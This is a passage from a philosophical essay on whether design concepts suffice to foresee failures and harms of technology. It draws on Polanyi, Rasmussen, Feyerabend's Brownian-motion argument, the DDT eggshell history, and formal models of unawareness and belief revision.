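| Abstract function | Flows of mass, energy and information | Water and heat go in, steam comes out, some heat is lost |
| Generalised functions | Standard processes, whatever the equipment | Heat transfer, containment of pressure |
| Physical functions | Mechanical, electrical and chemical processes of the parts | Coal burns, water boils, a steel wall carries the stress |
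| Physical form | Material, shape and location | A steel cylinder 1 metre across with a 10-millimetre wall |

Reasons for proper function run down the table, and causes of malfunction run up it. The engine needs steam at 1 megapascal, so the steel wall is 10 millimetres thick to contain that pressure. If corrosion thins the wall until the stress exceeds what the steel can bear, the wall tears, steam escapes and the engine stops. Rasmussen and Lind cite Polanyi for these two directions. In their view, an operator's task begins with a discrepancy between the proper function, worked out from the higher levels, and the actual function, which depends on what is happening at the lower ones.

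Rasmussen's levels came from records of people thinking aloud as they repaired computers and controlled process plants. In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), he reports that people looking for a fault often reason downward to establish what the proper state would be and upward to explain the state they find. He agrees with Polanyi that an event counts as a fault only in relation to an intended state or function. The records are good evidence that skilled people reason in both directions, but they cannot show that both are necessary. The boundaries between levels are also imprecise, since containing pressure could count as a generalised function of the boiler or as a physical function of its wall.

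### Physics inside the design record

Engineers routinely specify physical properties in their designs. A boiler's specification, for example, may give the grade of steel, the thickness of the wall and an allowance for corrosion. Agler reports a related objection by the philosopher Tihamér Margitay to Polanyi's claim that no physical description can define a type of machine. Margitay pointed out that industrial standards for nuts and bolts specify both their dimensions and their chemical composition. Agler suggests that Polanyi could reply that nuts and bolts are not machines, though Agler finds this a little ad hoc. Or he could concede the point for some types of machine and keep his claim for those that people can build in many materials and sizes.

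Neither reply helps with failures. If the specification gives the strength of the steel and a corrosion rate of 0.2 millimetres a year, the boiler's designers can calculate that the wall will thin from 10 millimetres to 2 in 40 years, and so derive a failure from terms in their own record. Polanyi did not really deny this. He wrote that operational principles must take the properties of matter into account, and in his lecture an engineer explains the failure. His argument separates concepts of purpose from concepts of physics, but the sufficiency claim depends on separating concepts in the design record from concepts outside it. Rasmussen made material and form the bottom level of a single description, and *Rasmussen's legacy* (2017) applies his hierarchy to engineering specifications, particularly requirements.

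A design record may contain some physics but not the physics needed to explain a failure. For example, a crankshaft can snap from fatigue when a load repeats millions of times, even if the load is much smaller than the one that would break it in a single pull. If the specification gives only the steel's strength in a single pull, a crankshaft with a smooth surface and one with fine scratches where cracks can start could both satisfy it, yet only the scratched one might snap in service. Fatigue is an outside concept for that design, but it would be a design concept if the specification stated how many cycles of load the part must survive. So Polanyi's argument does not settle whether a given machine's failures can be explained in its design concepts, and the only way to find out is to read the record.

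Some failures can be identified without examining the parts. In 1663 the Marquis of Worcester described a wheel that descending weights on its rim would supposedly keep turning for ever. Polanyi says he can show that the wheel's alleged operational principles contradict the conservation of energy. To do this he needs a law of physics, but he doesn't need to know what any actual wheel is made of.

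Software fits Polanyi's wording even less well. The chemistry of a computer chip would not explain the defects in Horizon, the Post Office accounting system, which were errors in a program. In *Up and down the abstraction hierarchy*, Lorin Hochstein applies Rasmussen's levels to a software delivery system he works on, and puts the source code at the level of physical form. If an alert fires because the system's routine checks have become much less frequent, he first asks whether the code has just changed. The explanation still starts at the lowest level, but the cause may be a line of code, written in the language used to build the system. Mullins states Polanyi's point more broadly, as a search for causes at a lower level of control than the rules, which covers programs as well as boilers.

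### Naming a failure without explaining it

Polanyi's claim that we can learn nothing about failure from a patent is too strong. If a formula φ in design terms defines "the boiler contains the steam", then "not φ" defines the failure in the same terms. Anyone who can state a function can therefore state its failure without using any physics. Polanyi comes close to admitting this when he writes that the conception of a machine "sets off by contrast" the conception of one that is out of order. Safety analysts have developed methods based on systematically negating functions.

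But naming a failure does not explain it. "The boiler does not contain the steam" describes both a dripping joint and a fatal explosion, without giving the cause or likelihood of either. To work those out, an engineer needs to know the thickness of the wall, the strength of the steel and the rate of corrosion. In the earlier terms, people can use negation to state a failure before release, but they usually need physics to derive that it will happen.

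Knowing the name of a failure can be enough for some precautions. A factory owner who knows only that boilers can burst may put the boiler in a separate building. Similarly, an operator can make a plant safe before its fault is explained. Rasmussen and Lind say that operators should first judge the consequences for production and safety, in case the plant has to shut down, then see whether other equipment can take over, and only after that look for the basic cause.

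Negation works only on functions that somebody has written down. If nobody has listed "keep smoke out of the engine room" as one of the boiler's functions, smoke in the engine room will not appear on the list of failures.

### Harm from a machine that works

Polanyi's argument concerns departures from an operational principle, so it does not cover harm from a machine that follows its principle. A coal-fired boiler can deliver all the steam its owner wants and still fill the street with soot. CFCs damaged the ozone layer even though the refrigerators that used them worked, and accidents can happen even when every component works as specified.

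Rasmussen's hierarchy covers some of these cases. Rasmussen notes that many physical arrangements can serve one purpose, and that one arrangement can serve many purposes or have a variety of effects. Rasmussen and Lind add that whenever designers choose physical means for a function, they introduce unwanted degrees of freedom, or ways the system can behave that its purpose does not require. Designers then have to check for side effects at the level above and add controls to remove the unwanted behaviour. For example, soot is not part of the purpose of heating water. It enters the design when someone chooses a coal fire, and an electric heater in the boiler would not produce any there. Side effects can therefore start with the physical means, as malfunctions do, and designers who think only about purpose will miss both.

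An investigator can expect to find the cause of a burst boiler in the boiler itself, but soot damages the lungs of people down the street, who appear at none of the five levels in a description of the boiler. Even if the designers knew the chemistry of the fire completely, they would still need medical knowledge to work out what the smoke does to those people.

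## Feyerabend's argument that some evidence is visible only from a rival theory

People can notice the effects of a technology in use, such as coughing near a coal-fired boiler, without recognising what those effects are evidence of. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend described a similar difficulty in science. He claimed that a fact that refutes an accepted theory can be familiar for decades, but that nobody can show that it refutes the theory until somebody develops a rival theory.

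In *Against Method* (1975), Feyerabend argued that some facts bearing on a theory become available only when someone considers alternatives to it. He was attacking a common picture of testing, in which scientists compare a single theory with the facts. That picture assumes that the relevant facts are available without alternatives, an assumption he called the autonomy principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend*, his view grew out of his work on quantum mechanics, and Karl Popper had already proposed something similar. Philosophers now call Feyerabend's view the "anomaly importation thesis", where an anomaly is an observation that does not fit a theory. Gillies (2023), in *Feyerabend’s Criticisms of Kuhn*, credits the name to Paul Hoyningen-Huene.

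### The schema

Merritt (2021), in *Feyerabend’s rule and dark matter*, quotes several versions of the argument. The version of 1965 has four parts:

1. A theory T implies C.
2. The world is actually in a different state, C′, but no experiment can tell C from C′.
3. C′ causes a large-scale process M, which C would not cause. M is easy to observe and may be well known.
4. A rival theory T′ implies C′ and connects C′ with M. Scientists can confirm T′ independently, and it promises to replace T wherever T still holds.

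Someone who has only T can see M but has no reason to connect it with C′, so M looks like a curiosity. Checking C directly does not help, because the instruments give the same reading for C and C′. Once they have T′, they can treat M as a sign of C′, and so as evidence against T.

Feyerabend's 1964 version of the argument has weaker requirements: T′ must cover the facts that support T, imply C′, and make some additional predictions that succeed, but C′ need not cause what those predictions describe. He called the success of those predictions an "indirect refutation" of T. He thought it stronger than a direct clash between theory and observation, because a direct clash leaves room for some other explanation of the apparent failure, while a successful rival explains why the theory failed.

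### Brownian motion

Feyerabend's standard example begins with the botanist Robert Brown, who in 1828 described tiny particles in water that jiggled constantly. The theory T is classical thermodynamics, whose second law implies that no engine can do work merely by cooling surroundings that are all at one temperature. A ship that powered itself by cooling the sea would break this law. Physicists call such a device a perpetual motion machine of the second kind.

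A particle moving through water loses energy to friction. If its jiggling (M) never fades and nothing outside supplies energy, the water's own heat must be driving it, which makes the particle a very small version of that ship. Thermodynamics implies that this does not happen (C), but it happens all the time (C′).

In *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962), Feyerabend set out what a direct proof would have required. Experimenters would have had to follow the particle's exact motion to find its kinetic energy and the energy it used to overcome friction. They would also have had to measure the water's temperature and heat flow precisely enough to show that the water lost as much energy as the particle gained.

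Some arithmetic shows how far out of reach this was. At 20 °C the average kinetic energy of a suspended particle is

(3/2)kT = 1.5 × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 293 ≈ 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T here stands for absolute temperature. Taking that much heat from one cubic millimetre of water would cool it by about 10⁻¹⁸ of a degree. The motion is no easier to follow. A particle one micrometre across and slightly denser than water moves at about 4 millimetres a second, but the water changes its course within a ten-millionth of a second, before it has gone even one nanometre. An ordinary light microscope cannot resolve anything much smaller than 200 nanometres. The physicist Marian Smoluchowski, whom Sirtes and Oberheim, in *Einstein, Entropy and Anomalies*, quote, wrote in 1912 that measurements of heat were too imprecise to offer any hope of confirming such fluctuations.

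The rival, T′, was the kinetic theory, which treats heat as the motion of molecules. In 1905 Albert Einstein used it to work out how far a suspended particle should wander. If x is the displacement along one direction after a time t, its mean square is

⟨x²⟩ = RTt / (3πηrN),

where R is the gas constant, η the viscosity of the liquid, r the particle's radius and N the number of molecules in a mole. For the particle above, this gives a typical displacement of 0.93 micrometres after one second and 9.3 micrometres after 100 seconds. Waiting a hundred times as long takes the particle only ten times as far.

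Testing this formula requires only a microscope, a clock and many repeated readings of the particle's position, not its true speed or the heat of the water. Einstein wrote that if observers found the predicted motion, classical thermodynamics would no longer hold precisely even for bodies visible under a microscope. If they did not find it, he wrote, this would count heavily against the kinetic theory. He did not then know that people had been watching Brownian motion for decades. Jean Perrin confirmed the predictions in experiments between 1908 and 1911. Physicists kept the second law but, following a suggestion by Leonard Ornstein, restricted it to systems large enough that such fluctuations rarely matter.

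### Whether the rival was necessary

In *Against Method*, Feyerabend wrote that we do not know whether physicists could have discovered without the kinetic theory that Brownian motion was *relevant* to the second law. He guessed that they would have treated it as an oddity. He was much surer that they could not have *shown* without the kinetic theory that it refuted the law.

Laymon (1977), in *Feyerabend, Brownian Motion, and the Hiddenness of Refuting Facts*, denied the second claim. He argued that no alternative theory was needed, or thought at the time to be needed, to justify descriptions of Brownian motion that directly refute thermodynamics. He held that successful alternatives lend only inductive support to those descriptions. Sirtes and Oberheim report that Laymon relied on experiments that Louis Georges Gouy began publishing in 1888. Gouy looked for outside influences that might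 drive the particles and found none that made a difference. He concluded that the motion persists in a closed system and therefore contradicts the second law of thermodynamics.

Couvalis (1988), in *Feyerabend and Laymon on Brownian Motion*, replied that the law was not refuted until physicists had confirmed the kinetic theory's predictions, and could not have been refuted unless some rival theory was confirmed. He objected to Gouy's method because an unknown source of energy might have been moving the particles, which was a real possibility in 1888, seven years before the discovery of X-rays. Other scientists kept looking for ordinary causes. Sigmund Exner proposed small currents set up by heat or light, and as late as 1904 Henri Poincaré, who knew Gouy's results, said that nothing yet proved the old principles would not survive.

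Sirtes and Oberheim add that Gouy believed in atoms, and that only this belief made his conclusion possible. This reply is weaker, because the belief may explain why Gouy thought of the experiments, but a sceptic could have repeated them and weighed the results without sharing his reasons. Feyerabend had also left open whether the relevance of Brownian motion could have been discovered in another way.

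Couvalis's objection weakens Laymon's case, because no list of excluded causes is certain to be complete. But the same doubt remains after Perrin. An unknown source of energy could still be moving the particles, though it would be an extraordinary coincidence if it moved them by just the distance that Einstein's formula gives for their size, the temperature and the viscosity. The rival theory therefore turned a reasonable suspicion into very strong evidence, which is less than Feyerabend's "no" requires. Feyerabend also wrote that the laws of nature made the direct measurements impossible. In 2010 physicists at the University of Texas measured the instantaneous velocity of a bead undergoing Brownian motion in air, and a few years later a related group did so in liquid. These measurements were very difficult, and nobody has made the corresponding measurement of the heat the surroundings lose.

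Two other critics questioned the schema itself. Larry Laudan pointed out that if T also implies the rival's successful prediction, the success cannot count against T. He is right, so the schema needs the added condition that T does not imply the prediction. Brownian motion meets this condition, since classical thermodynamics does not include molecules and could not have produced a formula containing their number. For cases where supporters of T later adjust it to fit the evidence, Merritt borrows John Worrall's principle that a theory gains no support from facts it accommodates by adjusting its parameters, while a rival that explains them without contrivance does gain support from them.

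Worrall found it unclear what Feyerabend meant by saying that C′ "triggers" M, and supposed that he meant ordinary causation. Feyerabend replied that any dictionary would explain the word. Worrall's question needed a fuller answer, because a rival theory can succeed in one area for reasons that have nothing to do with C′. In Brownian motion, C′ and M are closely connected, since the molecular impacts that transfer the heat also move the particle. In other cases the connection may be loose, and then the success of T′ is little evidence for C′.

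Merritt applies Feyerabend's argument to dark matter, the unseen matter that standard cosmology uses to explain how galaxies rotate. Experimenters have looked for dark matter particles since the 1980s without a clear detection. The standard theory does not specify how strongly the particles interact with ordinary matter, so a failure to detect them never contradicts it. Merritt argues that these failures nevertheless refute the theory indirectly, because a rival that changes the laws of motion and does without dark matter has made successful predictions of its own. This will not persuade anyone who doubts the rival's overall record, as many cosmologists do, so Feyerabend's argument can make a null result significant only for people who already find the rival convincing.

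### Kuhn on anomalies

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, thought rival theories came in later. In what he called normal science, researchers share a paradigm, a set of basic assumptions and model solutions, and use it to solve puzzles. The puzzles they cannot solve are anomalies. In *Feyerabend's humanitarian pluralism and its relevance for science-based policy*, Bschir (2024) describes Kuhn as seeing anomalies as the natural result of normal research. Scientists who know exactly what to expect are well placed to notice when it does not happen.

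Kuhn did think that a rival was necessary for *abandoning* a theory. Kline (1988), in *On The Intertheoretic Competition Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that the decision to reject one paradigm is always at the same time a decision to accept another. Kuhn's reason was that every theory faces anomalies, so if each one were fatal, no theory would survive. Feyerabend thought the rival may be needed earlier, before anyone can recognise the anomaly at all.

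Kline gives examples of scientists who rejected an idea without a replacement. In the 1830s some physicists held that the dark lines in the sun's spectrum arise because the sun's atmosphere absorbs part of its light. James Forbes reasoned that light from the edge of the disc passes through more of that atmosphere, so it should show broader and more numerous lines. He looked during the eclipse of 1836, saw no difference and concluded that the idea was wrong. Its supporters agreed, though they had no other explanation.

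Forbes's case is a good counterexample to the claim that nobody drops a hypothesis without a replacement. But it gives little support for doing so, because the sun's atmosphere does absorb the light, as Gustav Kirchhoff established in 1859. Forbes had taken the absence of a visible difference as a refutation, and a better theory of how the lines form would have given him reason not to.

Most anomalies probably come to light as Kuhn described, when a trained person's expectation fails. Feyerabend needs only some exceptions, and Kline notes that Feyerabend did not claim that a rival theory is always needed to reveal the evidence. But Feyerabend offered little evidence of how common the exceptions are. According to Gillies, John Preston counted 11 occasions on which Feyerabend used the example of Brownian motion, never with a detailed account of its history.

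### From theories to technologies

Feyerabend and these critics were arguing about scientific theories. None of them extends the schema to technology in this dispute, so Feyerabend can't be cited in support of the extension. In the extension, T is what the designers believe about the product's effects, C is something harmless that follows from that belief, and C′ is the harmful state of affairs that actually holds. M is a visible change in the world, such as an illness or the disappearance of a species. T′ comes from another discipline and connects the product with the change.

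The insecticide DDT is a good test case. Paul Müller, a chemist at the Swiss company Geigy, discovered in 1939 that it kills insects on contact. In his 1948 Nobel lecture, he said that an ideal insecticide should be very toxic to insects, act on as many kinds as possible, do little or no harm to mammals and plants, be cheap, and keep working for a long time because it is chemically stable. As with CFCs, the stability that the designers wanted contributed to the harm.

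In 1946, a year after DDT went on general sale in the United States, biologists at the Fish and Wildlife Service published a warning that it could kill fish and birds. They were thinking of poisoning, and did not foresee that birds carrying doses too small to kill them would lay eggs that broke.

| | Brownian motion | DDT |
|---|---|---|
| T | Heat at a single temperature does no work | DDT endangers a bird only by poisoning it |
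| C | The water's heat does not drive the particle | Birds that survive exposure lay normal eggs |
| C′ | The water's heat drives the particle | Exposed birds lay eggs with thin shells |
| M | The particle never stops moving | Eggs break and nests fail |
| T′ | Kinetic theory | Biology and chemistry of pesticide residues |
| Could instruments tell C from C′? | No | Yes |

The analogy fails in the last row. In 1967 the British ecologist Derek Ratcliffe reported comparing peregrine eggs from old collections with recent ones by dividing the weight of each shell by the egg's length times its breadth. From about 1947 the shells had become roughly a fifth lighter for their size. He needed a balance, callipers and the eggs that several generations of collectors had gathered. Anyone who thought to weigh the shells could have found C′ directly, without a rival theory.

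### What the outside knowledge was for

People could see that peregrines were in trouble without knowing any biochemistry. Ratcliffe had noticed broken eggs in peregrine nests in the early 1950s, long before he could explain them. In 1961 and 1962, after owners of racing pigeons complained that there were too many peregrines, surveyors counted the birds across Britain and found that their numbers had fallen.

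DDT also came under suspicion before anyone had the right theory of how it did harm. Charles Broley, a retired bank manager who ringed bald eagles in Florida, saw more and more nests fail from 1947 onward, and by 1958 he blamed DDT for making the eagles sterile. He was right to suspect the pesticide but wrong about how it acted. Much like Gouy, he had a good reason for suspicion but no way to exclude other causes.

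Attributing the broken eggs to DDT required knowledge that no insecticide designer's record contained. DDT turns into a related compound, DDE, which lasts for years and builds up in fat, so a falcon that eats many slightly contaminated birds accumulates far more than any of them carried. Chemists could measure such traces routinely only after James Lovelock invented a very sensitive detector in 1957. In 1968 Joseph Hickey and Daniel Anderson reported that American birds of prey showed the same thinning from the same year, and that herring gull eggs with more residue had thinner shells. This correlation could still have had another cause. In 1969 government researchers in Maryland reported that captive mallards fed DDE laid eggs with thinner shells that cracked more often than those of mallards fed a clean diet.

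The feeding experiment established the cause but not the mechanism. Biologists disputed for decades how DDE interferes with the gland that forms the shell. Outside knowledge still mattered in designing the experiment, because chickens and quail, the convenient laboratory birds, are much less sensitive to DDE than ducks or falcons. A tester who chose chickens could have compared the two groups correctly and still concluded that the pesticide was harmless.

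A rival theory that explains M can also be wrongly used to explain other evidence. British peregrine shells thinned from 1947, but the population collapsed only in the later 1950s, after farmers had begun to treat seed with two other insecticides, aldrin and dieldrin. The ecologist Ian Newton and others concluded that these caused most of the decline in Britain by killing adult birds, while DDE was probably more important in North America. Thin shells explained the broken eggs but did not by themselves explain the population collapse, and if investigators had stopped at that explanation, dieldrin might have stayed on the market.

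Müller could have understood the sentence "DDT makes birds lay thin-shelled eggs" in 1939. The designers had the words to state this harm, but they didn't know the connection between the chemical and the eggs. A wider group of advisers could have found some pieces of that connection by the 1950s in ecology, analytical chemistry and the study of birds. The design concepts were therefore not enough to attribute the harm to DDT, but the gap between them and the concepts needed was much smaller than the one between thermodynamics and the kinetic theory.

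Evidence good enough to attribute a harm may still not convince the people who have to act. In April 1972, after months of hearings on DDT, an examiner for the US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that the uses in question did not harm wild birds. The agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, considered the same record, accepted that DDE thins eggshells, and banned nearly all use of DDT on crops that June.

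## Reasoning about harms nobody has yet conceived

Consulting other disciplines could have helped the makers of DDT by the 1950s, but probably not the makers of refrigerators in 1930. An argument by the philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre implies that foresight cannot supply a concept that no discipline has yet, because predicting a new concept requires already having it.

### The invention of the wheel

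Popper argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that we cannot use scientific methods to predict today what we shall only discover tomorrow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically. In *After Virtue* (1981) MacIntyre illustrated the point with two people talking in the Old Stone Age. One predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it.

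The argument's two premises are that you can't predict that people will form a concept without saying what it is, and that if you can say what it is, you already have it. So nobody can predict the formation of a concept that nobody has. If a harm can be stated only with such a concept, nobody can predict that harm in the terms that identify it.

The wheel makes the argument look a little stronger than it is, because a person who can describe a wheel is close to being able to make one. Physicists have been able to describe a fusion power station for decades, but nobody has yet built one that supplies electricity to the grid. The argument therefore applies to concepts and has little bearing on inventions that people can already describe.

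Some harms also depend on a discovery that comes after the technology. The RSA cipher, which its inventors described in 1977, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number. In 1994 Peter Shor published a method that would let a quantum computer find these factors quickly, if anyone built a large enough one. To predict this particular threat in 1977, someone would have had to work out Shor's method.

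### Describing a harm by its role

A natural reply is that people can describe a thing by its role without knowing what fills the role. An engineer who has never heard of a particular compound can still say that the refrigerant may have some poisonous breakdown product. In symbols, with R for the refrigerant:

∃x (x forms when R breaks down, and x is poisonous).

The sentence contains only familiar terms, and it can be true whatever x turns out to be. It also suggests experiments, since a chemist can heat the refrigerant or shine ultraviolet light on it, collect whatever forms, and expose animals to it. If the animals fall ill, the chemist has found a harm before anyone has named the substance responsible.

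Outcomes are often easier to describe than causes. When Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, nobody could have said that they alter genes, because biologists did not yet have the concept of a gene. But any doctor at the time could have asked whether people exposed to the rays would have unhealthy children, and started breeding exposed animals to find out. In 1927, Hermann Muller showed that X-rays cause inherited mutations in fruit flies.

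Descriptions by role become less useful as they become more general. A chemist in 1930 could have written "Some product of the refrigerant removes something that people need", which covers the loss of ozone. But the chemist could not have designed an experiment from that description, because it does not say where the product forms or what it removes. "The refrigerant does some harm" covers every possible harm and gives no guidance. Neither sentence distinguishes the loss of ozone from other harms, so neither states that harm in the sense the sufficiency claim requires.

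A description by role can also be wrong about what kind of thing fills the role. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain irregularities in the motion of Uranus, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position. He later attributed an irregularity in Mercury's orbit to another unseen planet, which people called Vulcan, but it doesn't exist. Einstein accounted for Mercury's orbit in 1915 with a new theory of gravity, which no search for planets could have found.

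### Uncertainty and unawareness

An engineer who wonders whether a refrigerant breaks down into something poisonous is uncertain, while one who has never thought of the possibility is unaware of it. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, describes uncertainty as a lack of information and unawareness as a lack of conception. He adds unawareness to the economist Frank Knight's older distinction between risk and ambiguity. Under risk, people can list the possibilities and give each a probability. Under ambiguity, they can list the possibilities but have trouble assigning probabilities, and under unawareness, they cannot complete the list.

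Being unaware of a harm is different from giving it a probability of zero, which requires having thought about the harm and dismissed it. Someone who is unaware of a harm has no opinion about it, and normally none about its absence either.

In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, Fritz and Lederman (2016) distinguish two kinds of unawareness, failing to attend to something and lacking the concepts to think of it. Inspector Gregory, in the Sherlock Holmes story, did not attend to the fact that the dog did nothing in the night, but he understood it as soon as Holmes mentioned it. The distinction matters to a designer because a checklist can correct inattention but cannot supply a concept that its author lacks.

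### The theorem of 1998

Economists usually model knowledge with a set S of states, each of which settles every relevant question. An event is a set of states. For example, the event E that chlorine from refrigerants removes ozone is the set of all states in which it does. ¬E is the set of states outside E, K(E) is the set of states in which a person knows that E is true, and U(E) is the set in which she is unaware of E.

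Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that such a model has no room for unawareness if four conditions hold for every event E:

- Plausibility: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) and U(E) ⊆ ¬K¬K(E). If she is unaware of E, she does not know E, and does not know that she does not know it.
- KU introspection: K(U(E)) = ∅. She never knows that she is unaware of E in particular.
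- AU introspection: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). If she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- Necessitation: K(S) = S. She always knows what is true in every state.

The proof takes one line:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(¬∅) = ¬K(S) = ¬S = ∅.

Suppose she is unaware of an event E, and let U(E) be the event that she is unaware of E. By AU introspection, she is also unaware of U(E). Plausibility, applied to U(E), then implies that she does not know that she does not know U(E). But by KU introspection, she never knows U(E), so "she does not know U(E)" is true in every state, and by Necessitation she knows it. This is a contradiction, so U(E) is empty for every event E, and she is unaware of nothing.

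Dekel and colleagues use an example to show what goes wrong. In state *a* a human intruder makes the dog bark, in state *b* a canine intruder makes the cat howl, and in state *c* there is no intruder and no noise. Watson understands the noises but draws no conclusion from silence, so in *c* he still thinks all three states are possible. In that state he does not know that a man has broken in, and does not know that he does not know it, so he seems unaware of the human intruder. This happens only in *c*, so the event of his being unaware of the intruder is {*c*}. But the model also makes Watson aware of {*c*}.

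KU introspection is a formal principle similar to the argument about the wheel. According to Dekel and colleagues, a person may well know that there is something she is unaware of, but it would be unreasonable to say that she knows exactly what it is. A safety reviewer can therefore say that the review has probably missed a harm, but cannot say which one.

Several people have questioned whether the theorem rules out as much as its title claims. Fritz and Lederman object that the proof needs the conditions to hold in every state, including states that are in the model only to represent what somebody thinks. Their three-state model shows that a person can be unaware of something if the conditions have to hold only in states that represent real situations. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, instead blocks the second step of the proof by dropping the part of Plausibility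 used there for cases where "she does not know E" is true in every state. In those cases, that sentence expresses the same event as "it is raining or it is not raining", which somebody can know without ever having thought of E.

Fritz and Lederman also give their own impossibility proof, which needs the conditions to hold only in real states. Suppose that anyone aware of "not p" is aware of p, and anyone aware of "p and q" is aware of both. In a standard model, any event E is the same event as "E and S", where S is the set of all states, so a person aware of E is aware of S. She is then also aware of the empty event, because S is its negation. The empty event is the same as "the empty event and F" for any event F, so she is aware of every event. Fritz and Lederman avoid this result by rejecting the assumption about "and", and I think an example from geometry shows why they can.

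Every square is a rhombus, so "the tile is a square" and "the tile is a square and a rhombus" describe the same event. But a child can think about square tiles without having the concept of a rhombus.

### Models with room for unawareness

Dekel and colleagues traced the problem to using the same states to describe both how the world might be and how a person thinks it might be. If she is unaware of something, the states that describe her thinking should leave it out. Most later models separate the two uses in some way. In the earliest formal approach, which Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern published in 1988, each state comes with a list of the sentences a person is aware of, and she explicitly knows only what is on the list. Jing Li's model starts from questions, and people differ in which ones they can ask.

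*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) uses several sets of states, some richer than others. Schipper illustrates this with a firm whose shares are worth $100. The owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would cost $20 a share, and the buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would add $20. Neither is aware of the possibility the other is considering. The richest set has four states, one for each combination of whether the lawsuit and the innovation happen. The owner reasons with a smaller set that covers only the lawsuit, and the buyer with one that covers only the innovation. Both may be happy to trade at $100, since the owner expects the shares to be worth at most that and the buyer expects them to be worth at least that.

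The two planets that differ only in whether they have an ozone layer fit this model well. They are two states in the rich set, but they correspond to a single state in the set available to a refrigeration engineer in 1930.

However, only someone with the richer set can draw the diagram. Schipper makes a similar point about Fagin and Halpern's model. If the buyer saw the model, she would become aware of the lawsuit. We can use such models to represent the unawareness of other people or our predecessors, but not to list the possibilities we are missing ourselves.

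### When a new possibility comes to mind

Once somebody does think of a new possibility, the old probabilities have to make room for it. The usual rule for learning does not cover this, because it tells people how to respond when a possibility they had already considered turns out to be true. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 that they called reverse Bayesianism. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, state it for any two incompatible basic propositions A and B that had positive probability before:

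P⁺(A)/P⁺(B) = P(A)/P(B),

where P is the probability before the new idea and P⁺ the probability after it.

Suppose an ornithologist in 1950 finds broken eggs in a falcon's nest. She gives a probability of 0.6 to human disturbance, 0.3 to predators and 0.1 to bad weather. She then realizes that the shells may have been too thin, and gives that explanation 0.5. Under the rule, the old explanations keep their proportions of 6 to 3 to 1, so they fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Philosophers call adding a new explanation in this way "expansion". If she had only divided predators into crows and martens, which is called "refinement", the total for predators would have stayed at 0.3.

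The rule gives no basis for setting the number at 0.5 rather than 0.01, although anyone deciding whether to restrict a pesticide would care about that number more than any other.

Steele and Stefánsson deny that rationality always requires the proportions to stay the same. In one of their examples, you are wondering whether the film at a local cinema will be a thriller or a comedy. You then realize that the difficulty of the language matters too, and that the owner, who is rather simple-minded, will have chosen something easy. Because you associate easy language with thrillers, a thriller now seems more likely than before. Suppose you first gave each genre a probability of 0.5, and you now give easy language 0.9, and a thriller 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.2 if it is hard. The probability of a thriller rises to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65.

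A defender of the rule could say that the thought about the owner both expanded awareness and served as evidence. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) separates the two, treating a change of belief as an expansion of awareness followed by ordinary updating, though it also accepts that becoming aware of something can itself be informative. This saves the rule for the first stage but limits its use, because people rarely think of a new harm without also having reasons to take it seriously.

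Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, found a problem that does not depend on evidence of this kind. Suppose you are staying in a flat with Bob, a tenant, and his landlord, and you hear singing in the shower. You assign each of them a 0.5 probability of being the singer. Then you realise that there may be another tenant. Before this, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" had the same probability, because Bob was the only tenant you had considered. If the ratio between those two probabilities stays the same, the probability that the other tenant is singing must be zero.

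A designer who can think only of poison and fire treats "this refrigerant is harmful" as equivalent to "this refrigerant is toxic or flammable". If the designer must always give these two statements equal probability, they must give any other kind of harm a probability of zero, even after somebody has thought of it.

Steele and Stefánsson had restricted the rule to pairs of propositions whose relative standing the new possibility does not affect. Mahtani shows that this restriction helps with the singer example but fails for a coin. Suppose you know that a coin is fair and believe that the tails side always shows a lion, and then learn that some coins have Stonehenge there instead. Heads and the lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, just as the landlord and Bob are both incompatible with the other tenant, so the restricted rule keeps them equally probable. If Stonehenge gets a probability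 of 0.2, the rule gives heads and the lion 0.4 each, but because the coin is fair, heads should stay at 0.5 and the lion should fall to 0.3.

| Case | First old possibility | Second old possibility | New possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer, restricted rule | Landlord 0.4 | Bob 0.4 | Other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin, restricted rule | Heads 0.4 | Lion 0.4 | Stonehenge 0.2 |
| Coin, if it is fair | Heads 0.5 | Lion 0.3 | Stonehenge 0.2 |

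The second row is absurd, since learning about an engraving should not lead someone to think a fair coin favours tails. The two cases have the same logical form, so a rule based only on form cannot get both right. Mahtani concludes that a model has to include people's dispositions towards propositions they have not yet thought of. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that her cases show that people need to revise their picture of the possibilities before they extend their old probabilities to it.

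### Keeping some probability in reserve

Before anyone has a new idea, people can set aside some probability for "none of the above", which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. The ornithologist might give it 0.1 and scale her three explanations down to 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09.

Evidence then causes difficulty, because updating requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. Suppose eggs start breaking across the whole country in the same few years, which has a probability of 0.01 under each of the three explanations. If it has a probability of 0.5 under the catch-all, the catch-all rises to

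(0.1 × 0.5)/(0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.05/0.059 ≈ 0.85.

If the evidence also has a probability of 0.01 under the catch-all hypothesis, the probability of the catch-all stays at 0.1. But "none of the above" gives no basis for deciding how probable the evidence is under it. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought this question intractable, because answering it would mean predicting the future course of science.

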